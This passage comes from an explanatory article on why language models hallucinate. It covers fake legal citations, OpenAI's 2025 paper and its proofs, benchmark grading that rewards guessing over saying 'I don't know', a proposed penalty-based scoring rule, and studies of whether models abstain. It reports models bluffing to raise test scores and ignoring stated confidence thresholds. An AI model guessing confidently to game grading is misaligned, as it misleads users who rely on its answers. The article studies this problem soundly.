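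The number of users also grew a great deal. The Algorithmic Bridge put ChatGPT's users at 700 million when GPT-5 came out. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of people who get news from chatbots rose from 7% to 10% between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Reuters Institute's annual survey. If a model's error rate halves while people ask it ten times as many questions, it gives five times as many wrong answers. Rising case counts are therefore compatible with the large improvement that Altman predicted.

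They don't prove that improvement either. Testing for it requires giving different models the same task, which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson did for legal work in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against two legal databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of the time, a statistically significant worsening. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 in OpenAI's own tests.

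A change in error rates of this kind can't explain the fourteenfold rise in American cases between 2024 and 2025. Wider use and closer checking probably explain most of it. Liu and colleagues add that newer models put more citations in each document and choose less familiar cases, which take longer to check. So a court's workload can grow even when the error rate per citation stays flat. Their result doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that better models brought the numbers down in 2026, because GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025.

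Scientific papers offer a record of hallucinations that doesn't depend on a judge noticing the error. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after researchers began using language models, to a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. But nobody knows how many references AI tools helped to write, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for the models.

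Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That rate surely understates how often AI misleads people in court, because most of the 40 million probably involved no AI and some fake citations go unnoticed. Charlotin started his database to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem, and he has concluded that they aren't a major one. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He gives fewer interviews about them now, though he says "there is a lot of interest."

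## OpenAI's 2025 explanation of why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* is dated 4 September 2025, about three months after Altman's forecast window ended. Three OpenAI researchers wrote it with Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI called hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a base model to produce some falsehoods, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining mathematically. The claim about post-training rests mostly on an argument about incentives and is easier to dispute.

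### Why base models produce falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues think any model that learns to imitate the overall distribution of a body of text will make errors, even if it doesn't write one word at a time. Their explanation is more general than the one Emily Bender and Daniela Amodei gave in 2023, when both traced hallucinations to next-word prediction.

Their proof uses a text generator as a judge of statements. Take all the plausible statements a model could produce. Let V be the valid ones and E the false ones, with |V| and |E| for the number in each set. Now toss a coin. On heads, draw a valid statement from the training data, and on tails, pick a false statement at random. To get the model's verdict, look up the probability it gives to that statement, and count anything above 1/|E| as a verdict of "valid". The misclassification rate is the share of verdicts that are wrong. For any base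 model trained on error-free text, the following holds:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model's output falls above the 1/|E| threshold and how often the training text does.

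The formula follows from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts many falsehoods, the model generates falsehoods often. If the judge rejects many valid statements, much of the training text lies below that threshold, and when δ is small, so does much of the model's own output. Valid statements can make up only a little of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. The formula has a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake can happen on only half of the coin tosses.

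In a December 2025 talk, Vempala summarized the result as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate." He added that this can't be a complete explanation, because a model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The formula allows for this, since such a model's output is so unlike the training text that δ is close to 1 and the minimum error rate drops to zero.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If the model's output fell above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling the probabilities of all outputs above it down or up would make the model fit the training text better, and training tends to find such simple improvements. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less calibrated after it.

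Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the data. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to one question, or 364 for a birthday. The 2 is the number of acceptable responses, which are the right date and "I don't know".

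Suppose s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero. The error rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. By the same theorem, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20% in this case, so the lower bound is tight. If N is only a million, the lower bound falls to about 8%, because the third term grows to 0.118.

Facts the model has seen once matter, even if it could memorize them, because their number indicates how many facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, in which the share of a sample made up of items that appear once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model hasn't seen. A calibrated base model answers those questions about as often as its training text would, and those answers are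 guesses.

Better models can eliminate some other errors completely. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and correctly counts one. But reasoning can't produce a birthday that isn't in the data, though a web search might find it if someone has published it.

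### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

ChatGPT is a base model with further training, and that post-training could in principle teach it to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of the tests that developers try to do well on. Under binary grading, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday, where the chance is 1 in 365. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

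The researchers looked at ten influential benchmarks to see how common such grading is. Eight came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

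The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But it may also favor bluffing, because under its instructions a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

The survey is small, and it shows only that the incentive exists. Vempala described the work in his talk as "entirely theoretical", and the 2025 paper includes no experiment showing that hallucinations fall when a developer changes the grading. Developers also choose their own training rewards. OpenAI had already rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do tasks with missing inputs, without needing leaderboards to change first. One reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called the paper "a giant cope" that blames the evaluations for broken technology.

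That is too harsh, because the same incentive can exist during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a common method in which a model practices on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and gets a reward only when its final number matches the answer key. Declining to answer never gets a reward, so the model learns to give a number whether or not it is correct.

### The proposed scoring rule

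Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it should be 3 points, but the September 2025 text mistakenly gives it as 2. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the model's expected score whenever it is more than two-thirds sure.

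A 2026 version of the paper states the rule differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that this version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. The break-even point is the same, and the rule needs no penalty formula.

Negative marking is an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have used it, as have earlier versions of the American SAT, and hallucination researchers had already studied it. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that the rule should apply to the main benchmarks. They think a few extra hallucination tests won't change much as long as the best-known rankings reward guessing.

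The SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini show how much the scoring matters. These are the average scores per question, calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −0.56 | −2.01 | 0 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher under binary grading but much lower under either penalty. With either penalty, both models also score lower than one that refuses every question. OpenAI told neither model about a penalty, though, so these scores aren't a fair test of how well they can follow the rule. Under the binary grading they actually faced, o4-mini's constant guessing was the better strategy.

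### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Several other papers claim to prove that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They show that no model can learn every such function, so a model that people use for all kinds of problems will sometimes be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which came out two months after OpenAI's paper, argues similarly by listing all possible models and inputs, then constructing a set of true answers that every model on the list gets wrong somewhere. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't help, because the checker is also on the list.

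Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. Someone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer only from a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they count abstentions differently. If a hallucination is any mismatch with the true answer, "I don't know" counts as one whenever an answer exists. It doesn't count if a hallucination is a false statement presented as true, which is the sense that matters for Altman's forecast. In that sense hallucination is avoidable, and Bender's "This isn't fixable" is too strong as a claim about every possible language model. But the counterexample is a calculator with a database, which can do far less than ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that anyone can build a broadly useful model that never hallucinates.

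The proofs that hallucination is inevitable still allow for a model that is almost always right. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that for every model, there is a set of true answers for which it hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. It argues that this isn't a practical problem, because infinitely many inputs can still be a tiny share of what people type.

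Kalai and Vempala, two of the paper's four authors, had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated pretrained model has to invent some arbitrary facts. That result doesn't necessarily hold after post-training, which can make a model less calibrated and more honest about what it doesn't know.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of that earlier work, which treats a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the source the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something true that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from the training text, but still assumes that the text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, which would normally raise the error rate.

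### Whether models can follow the rule

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs a rough estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule can't supply that estimate. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' internal activity carries some information about their accuracy, so the approach could still work.

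The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* raises a harder case, in which a model doesn't detect that a situation is unlike its training data. The model may then be confident in a wrong answer and have no reason to abstain. The example is a well-known riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the boy's surgeon says "he is my son". The surgeon is his mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is obviously the father, but models have suggested that it must be the boy's other mother.

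The newsletter's writer was too pessimistic in doubting that hallucinations would fall "in any meaningful sense" until someone solves this general problem. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking already made far fewer major errors than o3.

Simply telling existing models about the penalty doesn't work well. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models on math, medical and science questions. The researchers told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their score. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 point to 100. According to Moon's summary of the 2026 version of OpenAI's paper, four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that always abstains.

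Moon's own experiment suggests that a rise in abstentions can be misleading. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold. Even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, they barely took the threshold into account.

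These models are much smaller than ChatGPT's, so the exact rates may not carry over. The results also don't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want developers to change what they optimize for, not just add a sentence to a prompt. Researchers have started to train models with such penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* proposes training a separate model for each penalty, while *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to train one model to follow different thresholds and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities. Moon, however, found that a 7-billion-parameter model he trained on some thresholds didn't consistently follow others.

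The established benchmarks have been slower to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, examines four it calls dominant, including GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU, and finds that none gives credit for abstaining. AA-Omniscience does penalize wrong answers, but it is a new, specialized test of the kind that Kalai and colleagues said wouldn't be enough. The Algorithmic Bridge had predicted resistance, asking why competing companies would adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' flaws.

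### What abstaining costs

The remedy also faces a commercial objection, that people may leave an assistant that keeps telling them it doesn't know. OpenAI says errors are worse than abstentions, and Vempala suggested that the confidence threshold for answering could vary with the context. A user looking for a film title might accept a guess that a doctor checking a dose would not. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and a company that sets it high gives up some answers that would have been right.

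How many correct answers a model gives up by abstaining depends on how well it picks the questions to skip. The error rate alone doesn't measure this, so *I-CALM* (2026) tests models in two stages. The model first answers or abstains, and after each abstention it has to give its best guess. These guesses show how many of the withheld answers were wrong and how many were right.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got almost as many questions right as o4-mini despite abstaining far more often. Those questions are so hard that most of the answers it withheld would probably have been wrong, so abstaining may lose more correct answers on easier questions.

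Declining to answer loses more right answers when the questions are easier. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and its confidence is also 80%. If it answers only when its confidence is above 75%, it answers them all and gets about 20 wrong. If the threshold is 90%, it answers none, which prevents about 20 errors but loses about 80 right answers. OpenAI could probably have reached a very low hallucination rate by June 2025 if it had let ChatGPT decline enough questions, but few users would have considered that the "much, much better place" Altman had forecast.
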